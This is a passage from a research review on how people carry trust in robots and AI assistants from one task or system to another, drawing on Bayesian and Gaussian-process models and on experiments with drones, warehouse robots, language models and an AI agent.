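Suppose that every prior mean is 0, every variance is 1 and σ² is 1, so trust in every task starts at 0.5. The robot then succeeds at task A. Its success at a task can be described as ability plus luck coming out above 0. For each task this sum has a variance of 2, and the sums for A and another task B have a covariance of *k*, so their correlation is *k*/2. A standard result for normal variables gives the probability that both are positive:

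P(success at A and B) = 1/4 + arcsin(*k*/2)/(2π)

Dividing by the probability of success at A, which is 1/2, gives the trust in B after a success at A:

P(success at B | success at A) = 1/2 + arcsin(*k*/2)/π

| Similarity to A | After one success at A | After two successes at A | After one failure at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A again) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
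| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first row matches Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* successes in a row. They match because these assumptions make every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. In the other rows, the evidence counts for less as the tasks become less similar. A task with a similarity of 0.8 gets most of the benefit, one with a similarity of 0.3 gets less than a third, and an unrelated task gets none.

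### Why success at a hard task carries further

The kernel is symmetric, so A is as similar to B as B is to A. In the example above, success at either task raises trust in the other to the same level. This conflicts with the experiment, where success at hard tasks raised trust on other tasks more than success at easy tasks did.

Any model that follows the rules of probability can produce this asymmetry only if it starts with different levels of trust in the two tasks. Trust in B after success at A is the probability of succeeding at both, divided by the probability of succeeding at A. Trust in A after success at B has the same numerator, divided by the probability of succeeding at B. If initial trust is equal, the denominators are the same, and so are the two results.

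Suppose one task looks easy, with a prior mean of 1, and another looks hard, with a prior mean of −1. Their similarity is 0.8 and the variances are as before. Initial trust is 0.76 for the easy task and 0.24 for the hard one, and the probability of succeeding at both is 0.217. Success at the hard task raises trust for the easy one to 0.90 (0.217/0.240), while success at the easy task raises trust for the hard one to 0.29 (0.217/0.760).

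| What the person has seen | Trust in the easy task | Trust in the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Success at the hard task | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Success at the easy task | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Failure at the easy task | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Failure at the hard task | 0.71 | 0.17 |

Success at the hard task raises trust in the easy one by 0.14, while success at the easy task raises trust in the hard one by only 0.05. The person already expected the robot to manage the easy task, so its success reveals little. The table also shows the pattern Soh and colleagues expected for failure. Failure at the easy task cuts trust in the hard one from 0.24 to 0.10, while failure at the hard task cuts trust in the easy one only from 0.76 to 0.71. If the model roughly describes how people reason, Soh and colleagues' hypothesis about distrust may be right, and the experiment may have been too small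 to show it.

Soh and colleagues tried two ways of accounting for task difficulty in the model. One makes the prior mean a weighted sum of the task's features, with weights learned from data. The other starts the model with an invented success and an invented failure, which represent the average person's earlier experience. Their positions among the tasks are learned from the training data. The invented outcomes gave better predictions in every test. Soh and colleagues suggest that initial trust is not a linear function of the features, in which case a weighted sum could not capture it.

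Other models build the asymmetry in directly. They describe each task by the capabilities it requires and each agent by the capabilities it has shown. An agent that has lifted ten kilograms can then be trusted to lift five, but its ability to lift more than ten is still unproven.

### Learned updates and predictions for new tasks

People may not update their trust as Bayes' theorem requires, so Soh and colleagues also built a neural model that doesn't assume they do. It represents what a person has seen the robot do as a list of numbers, which a recurrent neural network (a network that carries a memory from step to step) revises after each demonstration. Another network turns the description of a task into a second list of the same length. To predict trust, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. This design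 makes the model flexible, but its updates are hard to interpret, and the fixed Bayesian rule may be safer when data are scarce.

Soh and colleagues' hybrid model keeps the Gaussian process and its Bayesian update but adds a small neural network that learns a correction to the mean from the ratings. The correction was sometimes large even when the Bayesian update was close to zero. Removing the Bayesian part made the predictions worse, so both parts contributed. Soh and colleagues take this to mean that trust is not purely Bayesian. The network could also be correcting for a wrong kernel, or for differences in people's initial trust that are larger than a shared prior allows.

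Soh and colleagues tested the models on new tasks by removing all ratings of one task, training on the other 11 and predicting the missing ratings. They repeated this for each task. The errors below are average absolute differences between predicted and actual trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Household tasks | Driving tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| Neural | 0.166 | 0.174 |
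| Gaussian process with invented outcomes | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Gaussian process with learned prior mean | 0.174 | 0.202 |
| Gaussian process without difficulty | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Single trust score, updated after each demonstration | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Constant trust | 0.273 | 0.284 |

The hybrid did best on both household and driving tasks. Its error of 0.156 on household tasks is about one point on the original seven-point scale, a modest improvement of about a quarter of a point over the single trust score. Updating a single trust score accounts for two thirds of the hybrid's advantage over constant trust on household tasks and half of it on driving tasks. The rest comes from letting trust vary between tasks.

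The new tasks also closely resembled the old ones. For example, when the models predicted trust in "roundabout with other cars", the training data included the plain roundabout. Soh and colleagues trained and tested the models separately on household and driving tasks, so the results do not show whether a model trained on household tasks can predict trust in driving tasks.

The models represent a task only by the words that describe it. Each word has a standard list of 50 numbers, learned from how people use it in text, and a task's features are the average of its words' lists. This works well for paraphrases and for tasks described in similar words. CLeAR NUS's *If you knew a robot could navigate around obstacles*, a summary by the same research group, gives an example where predicted trust in a robot's ability to follow a person rises from 0.64 to about 0.90 after the robot has demonstrated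 other difficult navigation tasks.

But similar words can describe very different tasks. In another example, the robot has navigated around obstacles and failed to pick up a lemon. The model then predicts trust of 0.86 for "Go to the table" and 0.81 for "Navigate while following a path", which are both reasonable, but it also predicts 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon". Soh and colleagues explain that the word features don't capture physical constraints, and suggest using more informative features, which would not require changing the rest of the model. Because the predictions depend on how well the model measures similarity, low errors on 12 household tasks do not show that it will predict trust accurately for a different kind of task.

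### Trust stored at reference points

Designers of software agents that hire one another found a related solution to the same problem. In *Representing Context for Multiagent Trust Modeling*, Bradshaw, Rehák and colleagues consider an aid organisation's agent that hires transport companies after a disaster. A company may be excellent at moving durable goods on good roads but bad at moving medicine on poor ones. The agent therefore describes each job by the type of cargo, its size and the quality of the road. These three features form a context space, in which every possible job is a point.

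For each company, the agent keeps trust scores at a limited number of reference points. When a job ends, the agent adds the outcome to the score at each reference point with a weight of e^(−*d*), where *d* is the distance between that point and the job. To judge a new job, it averages the stored scores, weighted in the same way.

Distances between tasks depend on ratios, so moving 30 tonnes instead of 20 is a bigger change than moving 3,010 instead of 3,000. Each cargo type has a score for how much care it needs, with medicine at 5, food at 1 and durable goods at 0.2. If the three features count equally and have coefficients of 1, the weight for a difference in size is the smaller size divided by the larger.

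Suppose the agent's trust scores for a company are 0.9 for moving 20 tonnes of food and 0.4 for moving 20 tonnes of medicine. The agent now has 30 tonnes of food to move on the same roads. The food score gets a weight of 20/30, or 0.67. The medicine score gets a weight of 0.67 × 1/5, or 0.13, because the cargo type also differs. The company's trust score for the new job is (0.67 × 0.9 + 0.13 × 0.4)/(0.67 + 0.13), or 0.82.

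The weighted average differs from the Gaussian process on tasks unlike any the agent has experience with. In the Gaussian process, trust returns to its prior value as similarity falls to zero. In the weighted average, only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so if the agent has one reference point for a company, with a score of 0.9, it will give that company 0.9 for every job, however different.

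This limits one advantage that Bradshaw and colleagues claim. They argue that their method resists companies that build up trust on small contracts in order to cheat on a large one, because the small contracts have little relevance to the large one. But if the agent uses the weighted average and has seen only small contracts from a company, the contracts' tiny weights cancel out and the company's high score carries over in full. The method protects the agent only when it also has some record of the company's larger contracts, or when the underlying trust model accounts for how much relevant evidence there is.

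Bradshaw and colleagues compared agents with and without the context space in simulations, using two different trust models to calculate the scores. They measured how much more the agent paid than the winning bid once the cost of lost cargo was included. The results depended on how the companies behaved:

- When a company was equally reliable at every job, ordinary context-free trust did slightly better, because it learned faster from the same number of outcomes.
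- When reliability depended on the type of cargo, agents with the context space easily outperformed the others and soon came close to the best possible result.
- When reliability depended on all three features, learning took longer, but the context space still solved the problem.

They also repeated the last simulation with a distance measure that gave most weight to cargo type and too little to size and roads. They call the choice of measure crucial to the quality of the trust model. The same weakness produced the trip to the moon, although here a person sets the measure by hand and can at least inspect it.

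A regular grid needed 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 reference points for each company. Adding points only where jobs occurred required about 12 and gave slightly better results. Because the programmers decided what reliability depended on in these simulations, the results show that the method can exploit differences between tasks, but not how large those differences are among real companies.

Agudo, Fernandez-Gago and Lopez (2010), in *A Scale Based Trust Model for Multi-Context Environments*, take a simpler approach, combining a person's ratings from different settings without measuring how similar the settings are. In one example, a user is rated Good on a discussion forum and Very Bad on a photo-sharing site. Taking the lower rating gives Very Bad overall, taking the average gives Neutral, and taking the higher gives Very Good. For a decision about whether to trust the user with photographs, a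 weight of 0.8 on the photo site and 0.2 on the forum gives Bad. Agudo and colleagues offer no data for choosing between these rules, so the choice rests on an assumption about how much behaviour in one setting reveals about behaviour in the other.

### Later experiments with robots

Soh and colleagues studied only trust in a robot's competence. Several of them then helped run a larger experiment that also covered what people believe a robot is trying to do. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) recruited 400 people online and told half of them that they were working with a robot drone. The other half believed that another person was controlling it. Participants first saw how well the drone searched for targets in various kinds of weather. The drone's capability and its willingness to take risks for a larger reward varied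 between participants.

Participants then judged the same drone on two new tasks without seeing any results. Mapping, like searching, used the ability to take photographs in bad weather, but it involved no choice between safer and riskier options. Firefighting needed a different ability but did involve such a choice. If people carry over capability and intention separately, their estimates of capability should change less for mapping than for firefighting, and their estimates of risk-taking should change less for firefighting.

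The averages show this pattern. On a scale from 0 to 100, estimates of capability moved by 14 points between searching and mapping and by 17 between searching and firefighting. Estimates of risk-taking moved by 22 points for mapping and 16 for firefighting. One sentence in the paper states the risk-taking result backwards, but the reported numbers support the hypothesis. The differences are statistically significant but small, especially the three-point gap for capability. As in the earlier study, a small movement could also mean that people would have rated the two tasks alike anyway.

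Xie and colleagues also recorded whether participants let the drone act autonomously or spent points to take control. These decisions depended on more than overall trust. For example, people who preferred risky options were more willing to delegate when they thought the drone also preferred risk. This analysis combined all three tasks, so it does not show how people decided on new tasks specifically. Intention here meant a taste for risk, so the study does not show whether judgements of honesty transfer.

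*Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2024) presents the main challenge to these findings. In the first study, 26 people worked in virtual reality with a robot that repaired damaged tubes on a spaceship. They then met the same robot in a virtual warehouse and rated its capability and their trust in it for ten new tasks on five-point scales. A control group of 25 people saw the robot only in the warehouse, standing still. Median trust across the ten tasks was 3.4 in the first group and 3.3 in the control group, and the groups assigned similar numbers of tasks to the robot.

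Three of the warehouse tasks resembled work the robot had done on the spaceship, but experience there made a significant difference to trust in only one of them, fixing broken equipment. Median trust in the robot to do this was 3.5 among people who had seen it repair tubes and 2 among people who hadn't. Law and colleagues point out that the robot's welder was hidden inside its body in the warehouse, so only people who had been on the spaceship knew about it. Those people were using a fact about the robot's equipment to judge a new task, which may be sensible.

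In the second study, another 29 people saw a faulty version of the robot on the spaceship. It misheard an instruction, failed to recognise a damaged tube, got its welder stuck and announced a repair that it had already finished. Average trust in the warehouse was no lower than in the other groups. For fixing equipment it was 3, still higher than in the control group. But the robot corrected each fault and then worked properly, so its faults may have done little lasting damage. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) found in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair* that even an apology repairs some of the damage. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot that delivered bricks and counted them. When it failed, trust dropped sharply, and a sad face with an apology then recovered 44% of the loss in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task.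 The study compared the two tasks but did not test whether trust lost in one carried over to the other.

In their third study, Law and colleagues tested directly whether the similarity between tasks affects trust. They showed 52 people videos of the robot doing one warehouse task, asked how far they would trust it with another, and then asked how similar the two tasks were. Similarity had no significant overall effect on trust. Analysed individually, 12 people showed a positive correlation between similarity and trust, 23 a negative one and 17 none. They concluded that transfer depends on the individual rather than on properties of the task or the environment.

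That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. Each person rated only four pairs of tasks. If trust and similarity were unrelated, normally distributed numbers, half of all correlations based on four pairs would be stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, so chance would produce a mixture of positive and negative results. Law and colleagues also did not ask people how much they trusted the robot before the video. A person might trust any robot to stack boxes, whatever they had just watched it do, and such differences between tasks could hide an effect of similarity. Soh and colleagues avoided this problem by asking before and after.

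Still, the spaceship studies seriously qualify this finding. Their participants changed surroundings as well as tasks, and did not first sort the tasks by similarity. Under those conditions, which are closer to ordinary life, a few minutes with a robot hardly affected trust in most of the new tasks. With only 25 to 30 people in each group, the studies could have missed a moderate effect, but they would probably have detected a large, general one.

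Experience with one robot can also affect trust in another. In *Investigating Cross-Agent Trust Transfer*, Hei, Gioumatzidou and colleagues (2026) had people make drawings with two robots, a small humanoid that gave advice and a mechanical arm that drew. Accurate advice from the humanoid increased trust in both robots, while inaccurate advice did not change trust in the arm. By contrast, Richardson and colleagues found that poor performance by one algorithm reduced trust in unrelated algorithms.

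## How people carry trust in an AI system from one task to the next

The robots in the last section had visible features, such as an arm or a welder, that gave people some clues about a new task, but an AI assistant offers few. People use the same text box to correct grammar, plan holidays and ask questions about photographs, and nothing about its appearance shows which of these the assistant does better. Users starting a new task therefore have to rely mostly on their experience with the assistant on other tasks.

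### Carry-over between three tasks

Biswas and colleagues measured how much people use that experience. Their 240 participants each completed ten grammar items, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures, for 7,200 trials in total. The researchers scripted the AI assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. They randomised the task order and showed participants the correct answer after every trial.

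Before each task, participants estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the assistant's next answer would be right. Participants whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task tended to start the next with a belief 3.0 points higher, or 4.3 points higher in a simpler analysis. Someone who finished the grammar task at 80 rather than 40 would therefore start the travel task 12 to 17 points higher.

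Part of this relationship may reflect people's general outlook on machines rather than transfer. Someone who is optimistic about machines will give high trust ratings at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if they learned nothing from the first. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation did start each task with trust ratings about 8 points higher. The lower estimate of 3.0 comes from a model that gives each participant their own baseline, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this effect.

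The random order allows a better test, because chance rather than temperament decided whether a participant had just seen the assistant do well or badly. The assistant's accuracy on the previous task did predict the next starting belief. It added nothing, however, once the analysis included what the participant believed at the end of that task. That is the pattern to expect if experience changes beliefs and the beliefs then carry over. (The assistant was always worst at grammar, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing it fail from the effect of having just done grammar.)

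### Whether a rational user would start afresh

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust between tasks as irrational. Their ideal user ignores the grammar task when the travel task begins, because the two are unrelated. But the same assistant does both, and if assistants that are good at one task tend to be good at others, a user should take the earlier task into account.

How much depends on the correlation. Suppose a user thinks that assistants average 60% on every task, with the same spread around that average each time, and that an assistant's accuracies on any two tasks have a correlation of *r*. If the user ends the first task with a belief of *b*, the best straight-line estimate for the next task is

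starting belief = 60 + *r*(*b* − 60)

With *r* = 0, the user starts the second task afresh at 60, and with *r* = 1, the whole belief carries over. With *r* = 0.3, a user who ends the first task at 90 starts the second at 69, a compromise that statisticians call partial pooling. Biswas and colleagues estimated the slope of this line at 0.30 to 0.43, which is what correct reasoning would produce if the correlation between tasks were in the same range.

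In the experiment, accuracy on one task had a correlation of −0.5 with accuracy on the next. After a task at 90% accuracy, the remaining two averaged 45%, and after a task at 30%, they averaged 75%. Suppose a user learned each task's accuracy perfectly and carried over 30% of its difference from the overall average of 60%. Their starting estimate for the next task would be wrong by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for a user who always started at 60%. Carry-over was therefore negative transfer, where using earlier experience gives worse judgements than starting afresh. But participants could not know how the researchers had set the accuracies, and they may reasonably have expected the assistant to behave like other software they had used.

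Outside the laboratory, whether carrying trust from one task to another is a mistake depends on how strongly real assistants' accuracy on one task correlates with their accuracy on others, which Biswas and colleagues did not measure. It also depends on how well the user already knows the assistant. Each task helps a new user judge whether the assistant is good in general, but someone who has used it for a year learns almost nothing about its travel answers from one more good answer about grammar.

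### Slow learning within a task

A wrong starting belief would matter less if people corrected it quickly. Biswas and colleagues tested whether they do by constructing a Bayesian benchmark for each participant. They based it on participants' answers, before each task, about what they would believe if the assistant's next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong.

These responses show how firmly a person holds a belief. Someone at 60% who would move to about 64% after a right answer and 55% after a wrong one is reasoning as though they had already seen ten answers, six of them right. One more success would make it seven out of eleven, and one more failure would make it six out of eleven. The researchers used this imagined record to calculate how far Bayes' theorem would move the person after each real answer. People's actual beliefs moved in the right direction, but only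 about half as far as calculated.

Suppose someone starts the grammar task believing that the assistant is right 70% of the time, and holds that belief as strongly as if they had seen it get seven of ten answers right. The assistant then gets three of the ten grammar items right. Bayesian updating would lower the belief to 50%, because the combined record is ten right out of twenty. Someone who updates at half that rate would end up at about 60%, twice the assistant's true accuracy of 30%.

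The figure of one half may exaggerate how slowly people update their beliefs. Random error in the hypothetical answers would make people appear to follow the benchmark less closely than they do, and so would a habit of reporting beliefs in round numbers. Many participants also gave hypothetical answers that failed the quality checks, for instance by moving in the wrong direction, and the strictest analysis used only 3,430 belief changes. Looser rules kept up to 6,560 and gave nearly the same result.

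These beliefs were associated with reliance on the assistant. A belief 40 points higher roughly doubled the odds that a participant would let the assistant answer, while self-confidence 40 points higher roughly halved them. By these estimates, a 12-point difference in belief carried over from an earlier task would raise the odds by about a quarter.

### From one answer to another question

The three tasks in this experiment were broad, and real users often judge an assistant on less evidence. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examined what people conclude from a single answer. It describes how they do this with a "human generalisation function", which takes a question, a language model's answer to it and a second question, and returns the person's belief that the model will answer the second question correctly.

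Respondents first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test sets for language models and covered school and university subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles.

In a pilot that paired questions at random, most pairs did not change people's beliefs. The researchers therefore collected the main data in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and drew most of the next stage's pairs from those it ranked highest. They ended with 18,972 judgements.

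People's generalisations followed a pattern. A program given only whether the first answer was right ranked pairs of questions by their likelihood of changing a belief with an AUROC of 0.60. Adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69, and BERT, which was given the text of the questions, reached 0.81. The test favoured BERT, because the pairs came from the extremes of the range predicted by the sampling program, which was itself built on BERT. Such pairs are easier to tell apart than random ones.

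Errors seem to change beliefs more often than successes. For 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average probability of change of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. The actual responses show the same tendency. In one example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would probably affect beliefs about a hard chemistry question, while a right answer probably would not. Soh and colleagues also expected people to judge robots this way.

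A stronger reaction to errors need not be a bias. Let *p* be the probability that a person gives to the first answer being right. A consistent person cannot expect in advance that seeing the answer will raise, or lower, their belief about the second question on average. Hence

*p* × (rise after a right answer) = (1 − *p*) × (fall after a wrong answer)

If *p* is 0.7, the fall must be 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as large as the rise. People who expect a model to do well should learn more from its failures than from its successes, and some of the rises may be too small for them to report.

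### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues point out that people use their generalisations about a model to decide which questions to give it, and that this can undo the advantage of a better model. In their example, one model answers every arithmetic question correctly but nothing else. A stronger model can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who tries both correctly concludes that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the stronger one can do any mathematics.

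Suppose the user has ten questions of each kind. The user gives the weaker model only the ten arithmetic questions, and it answers all of them correctly. The user gives the stronger model all thirty, and it answers twenty correctly, so its accuracy in use is 67%. If a right answer gains *g* and a wrong one loses *l*, the weaker model is worth 10*g* and the stronger one 20*g* − 10*l*. The user therefore does better with the weaker model whenever a wrong answer loses more than a right one gains (*l* > *g*).

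For almost any pair of models, the way people choose questions could favour the weaker one. Vafa and colleagues prove that if one model is right wherever another is, and each gets at least one question right and one wrong, some way of choosing questions has this effect. The proof does not show that people choose questions that way.

To test real models, they used BERT to estimate people's beliefs about the answers of eight language models. Each model's score gives credit for belief in its right answers and for disbelief in its wrong ones. A weight α on the wrong answers represents the cost of mistakes. A user with those costs should rely on a model only when belief exceeds α/(1 + α), so a weight of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50% and a weight of 99 to a threshold of 99%. The scores for four of the eight models were:

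| Model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at 50% and the worst at 99%, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, went from worst to best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can induce false confidence. This is probably because a model that is usually right tends to make a good first impression, which raises people's belief in all its answers, including the wrong ones.

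The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. At 99%, the best and worst models differ by only 0.013, in an estimate based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The score also uses a weight of 99 instead of applying a 99% threshold, so it depends almost entirely on the average belief in wrong answers, which was a little over 0.6 for every model. Someone who relied on a model only when at least 99% sure would hardly ever rely on any of these models, and so would rarely suffer from their mistakes.

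All eight models date from 2023 or earlier. Newer models fail on fewer of these questions and on different ones, so the ranking should not be applied to them. The way people form expectations may last longer. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, studied this with a later model, GPT-4o, and with decisions that have no correct answer, such as how much risk to take or how much money to share. Participants made each choice for themselves, then predicted what the model would choose for a human user, with a bonus for coming close. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to the model's choice. Each person's predictions also leaned towards their own choices, and people with more experience of AI did not predict better.

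They also give a theoretical reason why improving an AI system can hurt its users. In their model, a user's loss grows with the square of the distance between the choice made and the ideal one. Suppose that a user loses 1 on average by deciding alone and would lose 5 by delegating to the AI, but sees only half the size of each of the AI's deviations from what people want. Half the distance means a quarter of the loss, so the user expects to lose 1.25 by delegating and sensibly decides alone. If a better version reduces the true loss to 3, the user expects to lose only 0.75, and so delegates and loses 3 instead of 1.

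### Errors on easy and hard tasks

If people expect an AI to find the same tasks difficult as they do, its errors on easy tasks should worry them more than its errors on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier findings of this kind. Raux and Dreyfuss found that people thought an AI less accurate after it made an error on an easy task than after an error on a hard one. Papenmeier and colleagues found a similar difference for a predictive model when they compared errors on easy tasks with errors on difficult or impossible ones.

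Both findings concern beliefs. In a preregistered experiment, Anthis and colleagues tested whether reliance changes too. They showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The bidding rules gave them an incentive to bid what the chance was worth to them.

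More errors lowered the bids, from an average of $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, and after rounding the difference was $0.01 with a standard error of $0.01. This estimate is not precise enough to rule out an effect as large as that of two extra errors.

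Difficulty did seem to matter to some people. Ratings of how useful AI is for getting things done fell more after easy errors than after hard ones, though the difference was significant only on a one-sided test. Participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. The researchers found this second pattern by exploring the data, so it needs a new test.

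The design may have hidden an effect. Participants who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones, and the successes may have offset the failures. Participants who noticed the pattern should also have bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, and averaging over all the new diagrams would hide that difference. Anthis and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that people mind an odd pattern of errors less when it is easy to learn.

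The bids also fell much less than the tool's success rate in the demonstrations, which dropped from 90% to 50%. For someone who neither seeks nor avoids risk, a bid of $0.27 for a $0.50 reward implies a 54% chance of success, and a bid of $0.21 implies 42%. Slow updating may explain some of this, but participants also had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, and many may have doubted their own skill.

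### When distrust spreads to other systems

Biswas and Vafa, with their colleagues, kept the AI system the same and changed the task or question. A bad experience with one system can also affect trust in systems the user has never tried. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) studied this with a survey experiment on several tasks in which an algorithm assists a person. According to Biswas and colleagues, distrust spread to unrelated algorithms partly because one algorithm's poor performance reduced participants' confidence in what people and AI can achieve together.

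People appear to generalise from one AI system to others more readily than from one person to others. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* reports four experiments in which an AI's error damaged opinions of other AI systems more than a comparable human error damaged opinions of other people, apparently because participants thought AI was inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports a similar pattern in moral judgements. Harmful behaviour by one AI increased participants' distrust of AI systems in general more than the same behaviour by a person increased their distrust of people in general.

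These comparisons show that people judge machines and other people differently, but not which judgements are more accurate. The formula for carrying beliefs between tasks also applies between systems. The more strongly two systems' failures are correlated, the more a failure in one should count against the other. Two products that run on the same language model will share many faults, so a user who distrusts one after seeing the other fail is probably right. A spelling checker and a route planner may share only the label "AI", in which case a failure in one is little reason to distrust the other. To show that people over-generalise, an experiment would need systems whose failures have a known correlation.

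Distrust does not always spread from one system to another. It did not in the drawing experiment by Hei and colleagues, where people could see that the advising robot and the drawing arm had different jobs. By contrast, participants in the study by Richardson and colleagues may have had less reason to tell one algorithm from another.

### From an investment game to a choice of teammate

The experiments on AI assistants mostly concern competence. Buntain and Golbeck (2015), in *Trust transfer between contexts*, studied something closer to honesty. Nearly 700 people played an online investment game with three partners in turn. In each of five rounds, the participant received $10 in game money and could send some of it to the partner. The game tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. One partner always returned slightly more than the participant had sent, another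 returned nothing, and the third returned slightly more in the first two rounds and nothing after that. All three were computer programs, but the researchers did not tell participants this, so the results probably concern trust in people.

Participants then chose one of the three as a teammate for a two-on-two version of the board game Battleship. Teammates could see and secretly fire on each other's ships. The surviving members of the winning team shared $50 in game money, so a player could gain by sinking a teammate.

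Of the 175 people who saw only the results of the investment game, 160 chose the partner who had always repaid them. Other groups also saw a record of how often each candidate had won at Battleship. The researchers had made up these records and assigned them at random.

| Winning records shown | Chose the generous partner |
|---|---|
| None | 160 of 175 (91%) |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | 177 of 208 (85%) |
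| 67%, 80% and 91% | 155 of 182 (85%) |
| About 20%, 52% and 85% | 35 of 47 (74%) |
| About 3%, 52% and 85% | 48 of 57 (84%) |

Of 56 people, 44 still chose the generous partner when that partner had the worst record, 67% compared with 80% and 91% for the others. Buntain and Golbeck conclude that trust from the first game influenced the choice more than objective information about skill.

Preferring the generous partner was often sensible, because partners could also cheat in the new game. Suppose the generous partner would never betray you, and a betrayal would lose you your whole share of the prize. A generous partner who wins 67% of the time is then a better choice than one who wins 91% of the time, if the other would betray you more than 26% of the time. A partner who had just kept all your money might well betray you that often.

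The same argument justifies choosing a partner with a 3% record over one with an 85% record only if betrayal is at least 96% likely. Some people still made that choice. Random assignment should have given the generous partner the 3% record for about 19 of the 57 people in the last group. Only 9 of the 57 chose a different partner, so at least about half of the 19 must have chosen a partner who almost never won. They may not have thought about it for long, because each dollar of game money was worth one cent in real pay.

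These results fit the idea that judgements of honesty carry over more readily than judgements of skill, but they do not test it, because no participant saw a partner's skill in one game and then used that knowledge in another. Buntain and Golbeck also warn that participants may have seen both parts as the same kind of task, a simple online game for money. Choosing a partner also doesn't always mean trusting them. One participant picked a teammate who had treated him badly because he wanted to sink that teammate's ships.

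### When trust differs by task

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) seems to contradict the evidence for carry-over. In the study, 20 computer science students did five everyday jobs with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can open files and send messages on its user's computer. After each job, the students rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 5, and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

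| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The researchers conclude that people base their trust on the task rather than on the agent. They attribute the low trust in the email task to the agent taking an action that affected another person and could not be undone. All 20 students said the lack of a confirmation step was the riskiest part of that task. One had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have stopped for a review first. High stakes alone did not lower trust in this way. A student could lose marks by submitting the wrong assignment, but the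 agent only gave advice about it, and trust stayed at 3.80.

However, trust was nearly the same on four of the five tasks, between 3.80 and 3.95, which we would also expect if the students were relying on a general impression of the agent. Trust was lower only on the email task. The students also rated the agent least successful on that task, so some of them may have trusted it less there because they thought it had done the job less well. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the email task and the assignment check differ in several ways, and that they cannot tell from their study which difference mattered.

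People can trust an agent more with some tasks than with others and still carry over trust from earlier experience. Suppose that after an agent completes a file search, Ana thinks it has a 90% chance of doing its next job well, and Ben thinks it has a 50% chance. If 30% of that 40-point gap carries over, Ana starts the next job 12 points above Ben, whatever the job is. Both may also think the agent is 20 points less likely to write a good email than to plan a good schedule. Ana might then start at 82% for the schedule and 62% for the email, and Ben at 70% and 50%. Biswas and colleagues looked for the gap between people like Ana and Ben, while the student study compared average ratings between tasks and did not test whether a student's rating on one task predicted their rating on the next.

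The timing of the questions also matters. Biswas and colleagues asked for starting beliefs before participants had seen the assistant do the new task, when they had only earlier tasks to judge it by. The students rated the agent after each job, when they could judge it by what it had just done.

Another explanation, from Pochampally and colleagues, is that people may carry over their view of an agent's competence but decide separately, for each task, how much freedom to give it. This is the difference between trust and reliance. The same confidence in the agent may justify asking for a recommendation you can ignore, but not letting it send an email you can't take back. To test this, researchers would need to ask people before every task how likely the agent is to do it well and whether it may act without asking them first.

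## Trust predictors and reputations moved from one platform to another

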